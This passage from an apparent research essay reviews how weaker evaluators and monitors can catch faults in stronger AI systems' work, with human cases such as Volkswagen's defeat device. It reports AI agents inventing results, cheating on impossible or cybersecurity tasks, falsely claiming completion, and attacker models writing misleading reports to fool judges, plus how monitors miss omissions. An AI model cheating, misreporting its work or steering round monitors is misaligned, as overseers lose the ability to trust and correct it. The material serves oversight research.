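Engels and colleagues did not find that stronger models hide faults better, but a larger study of ordinary mistakes, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifier saw a problem and a worked solution, reasoned in writing, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

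One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't due to strong models failing only on harder problems.

Their examples suggest that this is because a weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, which gives the verifier something to notice. A strong model that overlooks a case early on reasons consistently from there, so its solution reads like a correct one. Engineers would have the same difficulty with a report on the coating that made wrong assumptions about the water but reasoned soundly from them.

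More capable verifiers were generally more accurate. Accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematical problems, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o was barely more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model when the generator was strong.

The verifiers accepted most correct solutions, usually more than 70% and nearly all of those from strong generators. They rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, apparently because they reached a wrong answer themselves and marked down solutions that disagreed with it.

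None of these generators was trying to deceive, and many probably didn't recognise that their answers were wrong. The experiment therefore measures how easily evaluators mistake wrong answers for good work. A generator that recognises a harm could presumably also make its report consistent.

### Checkers from a different family

A different kind of checker might be worth having even when a stronger one isn't. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read a generator's answer and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same words. A very low probability counts as a warning. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything.

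The test measured how often the method rated a wrong answer as more surprising than a right one, which random guessing would do half the time. On multiple-choice exam questions the method averaged 73%, against 59% for one that relied on the generator's own uncertainty, which gives no warning when the generator is confidently wrong.

On these questions, the checker's advantage over the generator hardly mattered. Pairs in which the checker scored 6 points higher on the exam did as well as pairs 47 points apart. The result was 90% when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from a different developer, and 84% when it checked a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters.

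Open-ended trivia questions gave the opposite result. Checkers much better than the generator scored 78% on average, and those only slightly better scored 59%. Qwen-7B scored 42%, worse than guessing, when it checked Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge, since a checker that has learned the same falsehood won't rate it as unlikely. They didn't test checkers weaker than the generator, so their results don't show that diversity can make up for the gap that the water company faces.

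Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the company's checker and generator learned chemistry from the same papers, the checker will probably share the generator's gaps and lack what the generator worked out for itself.

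### Handing the logic to a solver

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, gave a weak evaluator a tool. A language model splits an instruction into small yes-or-no questions and answers them from the record of an AI agent's actions. It also writes the rules in a formal language, and a program called a solver checks whether the answers satisfy those rules.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, although the flight lands on 16 March. A language model that reads the whole record might notice the price and miss the date, whereas the solver checks every rule it has been given.

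The researchers tested this on agents that sometimes invented results when they couldn't do a task, for example by creating a fake file. They used 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs for each size of agent. Ordinary AI judges were right about 7-billion-parameter agents 78–85% of the time, and about 72-billion-parameter agents 62–71% of the time. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed at 91–96%, even when a 7-billion-parameter model did the judging.

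That is the best result in this section for a weak evaluator facing a strong generator, but it depends on how the researchers decided which runs were deceptive. They used the majority verdict of three leading models from late 2025, each of which judged every run three times. If all three models missed a deception, the researchers would have labelled the run honest and marked a judge that also missed it as correct.

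Detection was also less reliable outside this test. FormalJudge was right 64% to 84% of the time on two sets of cases testing whether agents had behaved safely or followed complicated instructions, even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic as its language model. Most of its errors came from the language model splitting an instruction badly or misreading the record.

Elaborate deceptions turned out to be easier to detect than simple omissions, because a faked chain of evidence leaves more traces. This is a problem for the water company, because its generator only has to leave the contaminant out of its report. The solver would detect the leaching if somebody had written a rule about year ten and the record contained the figure.

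### Splitting the work among judges

An evaluator may fail because it has too much to check at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested this on attempts to reproduce published research. Experts had already graded these attempts against long checklists, and the researchers measured the evaluator's agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

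Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 when it graded 116 items in one go, and it scored the same when the researchers gave it as much computing budget as a whole panel of judges would use. When they split the list among several copies of the model, each of which saw the full submission, the copies together scored 0.79. An older, weaker model working this way beat a stronger one that graded everything at once.

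A generator could exploit a weakness in the overloaded judge. When Akinwande and colleagues made the judge record which items it had checked, it marked about three quarters or more as unchecked. They then had another model write eight different cover reports for the same work, claiming each time that the work met every requirement, and kept the report that misled the judge most. On one submission, the share of failed requirements that the judge accepted rose from 8% to 30%, compared with 4% when the list was divided.

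In a similar attack on a model reviewing code, the share of faulty changes that passed review rose from 12% to 44%. Splitting the list made little difference in this case, because a reviewer can check most code changes separately without losing track.

Splitting the list also fails when the generator has a persuasive argument for each item. On legal documents graded by lawyers, a one-sided memo raised acceptance of unmet requirements from 33% to 51%, and splitting the list reduced it only to 40%. The researchers then set up a small debate by adding an opponent that argued against each item before the judge decided, and acceptance fell to 16%.

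In a further test, the attacker saw which items the judge still rejected and rewrote its memo, five times in all. A judge with a divided list accepted 55% of the unmet requirements at least once. With the opponent, the figure was 39%, but the judge also rejected between 24% and 31% of the requirements that the work had met. Attacker and judge were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the generator did not need to be more capable than the judge, only to have some feedback and a few tries. This test covered only 13 legal tasks.

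### Monitors that learn during training

In that contest the attacker learned between rounds while the judge stayed the same. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both sides. An agent is rewarded for results that look good. A monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and writes a critique, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether the record supports the critique. If it does, the monitor is rewarded and the agent is penalised. The monitor learns faster than the agent so that it can keep up with new tricks.

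The reported results with small open models were 26% better against deception than those of the strongest rival method in role-playing tasks, and success rates without deception were up to 39.8% higher in a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was clearly less capable than the agent.

They also prove that, in the ideal outcome of such training, the agent never deceives. The proof assumes that the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains by deceiving, as in the deterrence calculation, and that the verifier is sufficiently accurate. Suppose the verifier should award 1 point for a critique that exposes a real deception, 0 for a correct all-clear, and −1 for anything else. A right report and a wrong one differ by at least 1 point, so the monitor still scores best by reporting truthfully if the verifier's average score is off by less than half a point in every case.

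The theorem depends heavily on the words "in every case". If the verifier misjudges critiques about slow chemistry, the monitor may learn to approve coatings that leach. The theorem moves the requirement from the evaluator to the verifier, which has the easier job of checking a flaw that somebody else has pointed out.

### Warnings that come too late or do no good

An evaluator that knows about a harm won't necessarily act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged the sale of a used car between two AI agents. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would soon cost about $6,000 to replace, and was instructed to hide this. The buyer knew only the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and the usual market value of at most $12,540.

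A third model, with only 2 billion parameters, acted as a monitor. It read the seller's private reasoning alongside its messages and warned the buyer whenever it found concealment. Buyers with a monitor walked away more often, but the weaker ones often accepted a bad deal even after a warning because they couldn't turn the warning into a sensible counter-offer. Telling the seller about the monitor changed its behaviour but didn't end the concealment.

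The monitor had a very large advantage over the buyer because it could read the seller's reasoning. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's warnings by hand for false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many deceptions the monitor missed. The method would fail with a generator that recognised a harm without writing it down.

### Which advantages helped

The studies measure different things, so the rates in this table show the range of results and don't rank the methods.

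| Study and task | Who was stronger | What the evaluator achieved | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues: faults hidden in code | Generator, by 400 Arena points (projected) | Won 10% of games | Not measured |
| Zhou, Xu and colleagues: wrong maths by Llama-3.1-8B | Evaluator, with nine times the parameters | Caught 68% | Mostly under 30% |
| Zhou, Xu and colleagues: wrong maths by Qwen3-32B | Unclear, as the generator was newer but smaller | Caught 17% | Close to zero |
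| Gorbett and Jana: exam answers by OLMo-7B | Evaluator, by 15 points on the exam | Ranked a wrong answer as more suspect 90% of the time | Depends on where the user sets the alarm |
| Zhou, Sheng and colleagues: invented results | Generator, with ten times the parameters | Over 90% of verdicts right | Included in that figure |
| Akinwande and colleagues: legal work, with an opponent | Neither | Never accepted 61% of unmet requirements in five rounds | 24–31% |

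Giving the evaluator more information seems to have helped most. Judges did much better when debaters could quote a text the judges could not see, and even a tiny monitor could expose a much larger seller by reading its reasoning. A tool helped a great deal when the task could be reduced to written rules. A checker from a different model family was as useful as a stronger checker on exam questions but much less useful on trivia. A stronger checker helped on problems of medium difficulty. A larger computing budget did almost nothing for a single judge with too much to check, but dividing the same budget among several judges helped.

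Even the best of these rates is an average. FormalJudge could score 91–96% by catching every fake file and missing every omission about slow chemistry, and a generator can choose which kind to submit.

The samples are also too small to support a claim about every harm. Even if an evaluator caught all 200 deceptive runs, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, which would let through 150 of 10,000 harmful proposals.

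Engels and colleagues point out that small miss rates matter more when a company relies on the same kind of check repeatedly and a single failure is irreversible. At 99% success per round, a water company that buys one new coating a week would more likely than not have a failure within 16 months.

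## Human designs whose makers knew the fault

Outside the laboratory, people have sold or written things they knew were faulty, and buyers and inspectors had to find the faults without help. Three examples are a household appliance, a set of short computer programs and a car engine. In each case, the maker was not much cleverer than the people checking the work.

### The air conditioner with one hose

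A portable air conditioner blows hot air out of a window through a hose. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth explains the problem with single-hose models. They take in air from the room, pump heat from one part of it to the other, return the cooled part to the room and blow the heated part out of the window. Outdoor air, which is warm on a hot day, then comes into the house through gaps to replace the air that left. A two-hose model draws much of the air it heats from outdoors, so it pulls less warm air into the house.

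The machine still cools the room, because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that leaks in. Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that the leak cancels as

(outdoor − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust − indoor temperature).

If it is 90°F (32°C) outdoors and 80°F (27°C) indoors, and the exhaust is 130°F (54°C), the loss is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If the exhaust is only 100°F (38°C), the loss is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, because the same amount of air removes less heat when the exhaust is cooler.

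The top-rated machine Wentworth found on Amazon had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. None of the reviews he saw mentioned the hot air. One owner of a similar machine wrote in the comments that it had disappointed him for reasons he couldn't explain, until he realised it was blowing his cooled air out of the house. Wentworth cited the case as support for his view that people overlook serious faults in the things they buy.

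The manufacturers had known about the fault for years. In 2015 the US Department of Energy was writing its first official test for portable air conditioners. The industry's own test did not count the heat brought in by incoming outdoor air, so the department proposed to subtract it, assuming an outdoor temperature of 95°F (35°C). The Appliance Standards Awareness Project (2015), a group that campaigns for efficiency rules, supported the proposal in a letter. It pointed out that three of the one-hose machines in the department's sample had negative cooling capacity by that measure, meaning they would heat the house on such a day.

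According to the Department of Energy's final rule, *Energy Conservation Program* (2016), the manufacturer De' Longhi objected that this change would hit one-hose machines hardest and drive them off the market. It also argued that they are lighter, smaller and easier to install. De' Longhi and the manufacturers' association said that no single temperature could represent the incoming air, since some of it may come from a cool basement or an air-conditioned room.

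If the Department of Energy insisted on counting the incoming air, they wanted it to assume a temperature of 70°F (21°C). The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2015) records that De' Longhi would accept 80.6°F (27°C) at most. The test assumed that the room was at about 80°F, so incoming air at 70°F would have counted as extra cooling, while air at 80.6°F would have made almost no difference. Another manufacturer, Friedrich, remarked that 70°F was low for a day when anyone needs air conditioning.

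The department gave 20% of the weight to a 95°F day and 80% to an 83°F (28°C) day. The lower figure was the average temperature over the hottest 750 hours of the year in places where people are likely to use these machines. The average gap between outdoors and indoors is then 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3, or 5.4°F. With an exhaust of 130°F, Christiano's formula gives a loss of 11% for that gap, compared with 30% on the 95°F day. Wentworth doubted that anyone sets up a portable air conditioner to cool a room by three degrees. Christiano also thought the official figure too generous and guessed that a gap of ten degrees was more typical.

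### Wentworth's test

Both men accepted that the machine draws in hot air, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Christiano expected one hose to lose 25–30% of the cooling on a 90°F day, so two hoses would provide 33–43% more cooling. He repeated this estimate under *Preregistration*, the April 2022 post in which Wentworth announced his test and prediction in advance. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and thought it would most likely double.

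*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports a test of a one-hose air conditioner by its owner, who had owned it since 2019. In June 2022 he attached a cardboard tube as a second hose and hung thermometers around the room.

| Setting | Outdoor minus indoor temperature, one hose | Outdoor minus indoor temperature, two hoses |
|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F |
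| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F |

The second hose increased the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by only 10% on low fan and 19% on high, so both predictions were wrong. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. The air conditioner therefore did not cause most of the difference.

Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off. On high fan, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about twice as much, as he had predicted. Another reasonable calculation, which subtracts 13.1°F from each of the high-fan gaps, gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, an improvement of about 60%. The results differ because the outdoor temperature fell during the run with the machine off. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the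 data.

In Christiano's summary, the loss had been "too hard to measure". He also raised his calculated estimate of it from 25–30% to 40%. The exhaust was cooler than he had assumed, which doubled the estimate, but he now thought only about half of the air blown out brought extra outdoor air in, which halved it again. Humidity, which he had ignored, raised it by half. A 40% loss would mean that two hoses cool the room by 67% more, which is above the 50% Wentworth had bet on but short of double.

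Wentworth and Christiano drew different lessons. A second hose costs about $20 and the machine $300–500, so Wentworth concluded that buyers would choose two hoses if they understood the problem. He still thought such faults were common, though he said he was slightly concerned that he was avoiding evidence against this. Christiano thought buyers judge a machine by how cool they and the room feel, and so overestimate its value by only about 10%. He also thought many people reasonably prefer a machine that is easier to install. In his view, regulators and reviewers understood the problem well, so it was a poor example of a fault that nobody notices.

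Each is right about a different evaluator. The buyers lacked information, because the cooling figure on many boxes left out the incoming air. Most also lacked the understanding to connect a warm house with the hose they could see. Professional reviewers did little better. The review site Wirecutter tested one machine with one hose and with two and found little difference, but Wentworth's post reports that it had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The department had enough information and understanding to find the fault, and then had to decide how much weight to give it.

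The fault became known gradually. The manufacturers' comments were public by 2015, but the machine Wentworth criticised in 2022 still didn't list the Department of Energy's adjusted cooling figure. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project says the department finished its first efficiency standard for these machines at the end of 2016 but published it only after the courts forced it to. Manufacturers had to comply from 10 January 2025, about ten years after the department proposed to count the hot air.

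Wentworth acknowledged that he chose this example because it suited his argument, so the example can show that such a fault exists but not how common such faults are.

### Programs written to fool a reader

The Underhanded C Contest tested how much it helps reviewers to see all of a program's code. Scott Craver of Binghamton University started it in 2005, and it ran in most years until 2015. Entrants wrote a short C program that had to be as clear and innocent-looking as possible while secretly doing something harmful, such as miscounting votes. The main goal was to get past other programmers who read the code, according to *2014 Winners* (XcottCraver, 2015).

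The 2015 task came from a real problem in arms control. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by comparing its radiation with a reference measurement. Entrants had to write a program that made this comparison but would accept a fake under realistic conditions, and would almost never do so by accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, sponsored the task, and the contest had over 40 entries.

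The judges did not find all the entries convincing. About a third used the same trick, and *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) explains that most of these missed the short list, some because an experienced programmer would probably have become suspicious. Other entries worked only under conditions that a cheating country could not easily arrange. Experts therefore catch many hidden faults, but a cheating programmer would use the ones they miss.

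Knowing that a program is malicious doesn't always make the fault easy to find. The 2008 contest had over 100 entries, and the judges said it was not easy to work out what each one secretly did. That year's rules also gave extra points if the fault would look like an honest mistake once someone found it. An inspector who finds such a fault may correct it without punishing anyone, which would weaken deterrence.

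David Wheeler, a security specialist who had entered an earlier contest of this kind, studied the public examples for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. His *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020) leaves out programs that are obviously hard to read, because a reviewer can refuse them for that reason alone. Christiano gives the same answer to the program that may never halt, but it doesn't help with code that seems perfectly clear. Wheeler opened one example in an editor that colours different parts of a program differently, and still didn't notice the colours that revealed the fault. He also quotes the organiser of a similar contest, who found it easier to skip over code that came with a good explanation. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers were similarly reassured by details they could confirm.

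Wheeler was nevertheless fairly optimistic. Many of the programs exploited the same few weaknesses, and he concluded that a few simple countermeasures could greatly reduce the risk. The developers of Solidity, a language for contracts that run on a blockchain, used the entries in one contest to improve their automatic warnings. But the winners of a cryptography contest often relied on very technical weaknesses. For these, Wheeler advised having specialists review the code in depth, which depends on the reviewers knowing about as much as the author.

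The reviewers had all the information and, because the programs were short, enough computing power, but they didn't understand the fault until somebody explained it. The contest's website usually explains an entry in a few paragraphs, after which a C programmer can see what is wrong. These programs therefore don't meet Christiano's test, which requires a vulnerability that stays hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. They do support Wentworth's worry that nobody will point out the fault.

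The contest can't show how long such a fault would survive, because the organisers revealed the faults when they published the results. It also gives no detection rate, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious and had no honest programs to compare them with. A real attempt gives some idea of how to catch such faults. In 2003 someone tried to hide a weakness in the Linux operating system with a change that differed from harmless code by one character. Developers caught it quickly, without needing to understand the code, because the change had no matching record of approval.

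### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's case is closest to the water company's, because Volkswagen knew of a harm and its cars passed the official test for years. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. From the late 2000s, most new cars in the United States could emit no more than 0.07 grams of these gases per mile. Regulators checked this in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

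Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. According to the statement of facts it agreed to, its staff realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the emissions limit and attract enough American buyers. They used software that recognised the official test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, ran the pollution controls properly during the test, and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen sold cars with this software in the United States from 2008, and they passed the test every year until 2015.

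The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed the fraud while trying to show that diesel cars built for America's strict limits were also clean on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove one of the Volkswagens from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly met the limit, so the engineers couldn't blame the excess on road driving alone.

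They published these results in May 2014, but Volkswagen didn't admit the cheating for another 16 months. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problems. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that they still emitted too much, and kept asking questions. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that the cars behaved differently during the test. The company confessed on 3 September, after American regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

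On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 cars in the country emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. Four days later Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A car driven 12,000 miles a year emits about 34 kilograms at 40 times the limit, compared with 0.84 kilograms at the limit.

The regulators lacked information. They had enough computing power, and recognising a figure 35 times over a limit takes no special understanding. But the official test produced no figures from the road, and Volkswagen did not disclose the software, although the law required it to. Because the test was public, Volkswagen could prepare for it, but not for a group of engineers with their own equipment on an ordinary road. The engineers had the advantage described in Mahran's theorem about sources of evidence that a system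 can't influence.

In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about a billion dollars after the US government accused them of using software that made the engines pollute more on the highway than in the test. Although regulators now knew about this method of cheating, they began to require road testing only for trucks and continued to approve cars in the laboratory.

The case also shows that the threat of punishment can fail to deter. By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros, far more than it could have expected to earn from these cars in America. The people who approved the software either did not expect to be caught or did not think about what would happen if they were. The penalty came years after the cars had released their pollution.

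### What known cases leave out

We know about these faults because somebody exposed them, so faults in human designs look easier to detect than they are. Suppose companies hid 1,000 faults ten years ago, and each one still hidden has a 10% chance of being exposed each year. About 651 are now known, and they took 4.6 years to find on average. Someone who studied only those cases would underestimate the average for all 1,000, which is ten years, because the other 349 are still hidden and some will stay hidden for decades.

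Nobody can count hidden faults, but inspectors often find more once they start looking. After the Volkswagen scandal, American regulators tested other diesel vehicles in new ways. In January 2017 they accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed engine software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The company denied that it had set out to cheat and settled in 2019. Regulators might never have examined that software closely if the group that tested the Volkswagens had picked three other cars.

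Companies also leave evidence outside the product itself. Volkswagen's plan needed engineers, managers and suppliers, who wrote emails and attended meetings. Employees deleted thousands of documents in 2015, but investigators still reconstructed much of what had happened, and one employee's disclosure helped to end the concealment. A single AI system that hides a harm in a design needs no accomplices and may write nothing down. But developers can rerun an AI system on the same task or a slightly changed one, thousands of times if necessary, and look for differences, which regulators can't do with the people who designed an engine.

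The biggest difference between these cases and that of a generating system is the gap in ability between maker and evaluator. Volkswagen's engineers, the programmers in the contest and the makers of air conditioners all worked from knowledge that other specialists shared, so an inspector with the right measurement or explanation could usually see the fault, even where its size was in dispute. In the finished simulation, an unnamed fragment rises in year eight and no chemist can say what it means. Evaluators of human designs have often missed faults they could easily have understood, but there are few examples of a fault that the maker understood and the evaluators could not.

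## What is seen when AI systems are in use

Regulators could understand the fault in Volkswagen's engines as soon as somebody measured it, but AI systems have already produced work that people accept without understanding it. In November 2026 mathematicians certified a proof that nobody had read in full. This was safe because a computer can check every step of a proof. A computer can check much less of an ordinary program, and very little of open-ended research.

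### A proof that nobody had read

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to how prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood.

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks and released the proof on 20 November 2026, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At five seconds a line, someone reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about twelve years to read it. A machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be unreadable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports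 that he did not consider himself an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that breaks an argument into very small steps. If one line establishes that no even number above 2 is prime, and another that 18 is an even number above 2, a third line may conclude that 18 is not prime. A program called the kernel checks that the third line follows from the other two by one of a short list of rules, which apply whatever "prime" means. It checks every step this way and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. An obfuscated argument would therefore fail this check, however long it was. As with the exam timetable, the answer was very hard to find but quick to check.

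The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. A generator trying to get a false proof accepted might look for a bug in the checker, so they used several checkers, some written in different programming languages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker finished in about three minutes and another in about 28. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

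The claim that an evaluator can detect every harm the generating system recognises is very nearly true for one kind of fault, a proof step that does not follow. If Claude had known of a bad step, the checkers would have found it, even if Claude was much cleverer than they were. A longer proof takes more time to check but no more intelligence.

This guarantee doesn't cover whether the statement at the top of the file is the one people wanted. If somebody had defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it never equalled zero, the hypothesis would be true because there were no zeros to consider, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. People have to rule this out by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. This was much easier here because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib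 more than a year before the proof existed. Sutherland, one of the verifiers, confirmed that Alpöge's proof was a proof of Mathlib's statement and that it assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the files do besides proving the theorem. Lean source files can run code while a computer processes them, so a valid proof could come with harmful code, and the kernel would still accept the proof. The verifiers dealt with this by checking an inert copy that contained only the argument.

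Both gaps would matter more to the water company. Its generator might prove that the contaminant never exceeds the legal limit, given a list of chemical reactions and their rates. The kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from the list, but the proof would be valid even if the list left out the reaction that releases the contaminant. The generator may also be the only one able to write that list, whereas mathematicians with no stake in the outcome wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

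### Software flaws that people had missed

A computer can partly check a program by running tests and confirming reported security holes, but nobody has a complete formal statement of everything an operating system should never do.

AI systems have become very good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. By mid-November 2026 the public record for the year contained more than 100,000 of them, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

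October's figure is more than twelve times the monthly average of Microsoft's busiest earlier year. Microsoft's programmers are very unlikely to have introduced so many flaws in a few weeks. Most were presumably already in products people were using, some probably for years, and had got past Microsoft's reviewers and everyone else who had looked. Earlier review had therefore caught only some of the flaws, but the new counts don't show what share, since nobody knows how many are left.

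The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If attackers had no use for any of the extra flaws, that share should have fallen by about half. This is only moderate evidence that the extra flaws are serious, because AI may also be helping attackers exploit flaws they would once have ignored.

These counts provide little direct evidence about recognised harms because, as far as anyone knows, the programmers who wrote the faulty code were unaware of the flaws. They show how many flaws a better evaluator can find in the work of makers no stronger than itself. But a model that can spot a flaw in someone else's program can probably spot the same flaw in its own, so as AI reviewers improve, more of the faults in AI-written code become recognised harms.

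Finding a flaw does not remove it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the rest may be recent reports, or may have been repaired without the ledger showing it yet. But maintainers have to confirm each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and AI has sped up reporting far more than repairs. Until they finish, people go on using software with a known flaw. The water company would be in the same position if it learned that thousands of pipes already in the ground were leaching, when it could have refused the coating beforehand at very little cost.

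AI companies have a similar timing problem with code that their own agents write. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit, studied how these companies oversee the agents, and Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises the results. OpenAI has a strong model read about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning can therefore come after the company has adopted the code. The 99.9% is the share of traffic the model reads, not the share of faults it catches.

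The agents also send reviewers their own account of what they did, which makes reviewers prone to the confirmation bias seen in the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers. Over months, the agents' code and tests become the standard for judging later work. If the agents consistently overlook some kind of fault, the tests will miss it too. This analysis relies on the companies' public descriptions of their procedures, and one of its methods assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under pressure, which would be false of an agent actively working around its reviewers.

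### Research that looks right

Some questions can't be tested directly or checked against a known answer. Leike and others hope that AI agents will take over much of alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They focus on the judgment at the end of the research, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't measure this directly, because nobody can safely put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to infer it from substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

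Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in this work to become concentrated among the kinds that reviewers miss. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's work contains 1,000 errors, of which reviewers would notice 900. If training removes 95% of the noticeable errors and none of the rest, it leaves 45 that reviewers would notice and 100 that they wouldn't. The work now has far fewer errors, but reviewers catch only 31% of them instead of 90%. Reviewers also see far fewer errors than before, so they will probably trust the agent more.

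Some of the remaining errors may be ones that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden aims and gives the file a name that reveals its purpose, so the model being tested could recognise the test. A reviewer who expects human mistakes might not think to check the file name.

Combining the evidence from several papers can mislead people even when each paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will be misleading only about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one in five chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all misleading is also one in five. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and people may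 not know which ones.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists once believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, but gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't depend on this kind of correction, because people might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

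Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The newer models that Gray Swan tested cheated much less often, though in different scenarios. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they knew any reported success was false. Someone who gives an agent an open research question doesn't know whether it has an answer, so they can't as easily tell an honest success from an invented one.

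AISI also tried to find out what generators know by asking them. In July 2026 it reported running five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, and when asked afterwards, they both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models had written almost no reasoning about the step in question, so reading their reasoning didn't settle what they knew either. AISI doesn't think the models meant to deceive anyone. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training affects cheating more than ability does.

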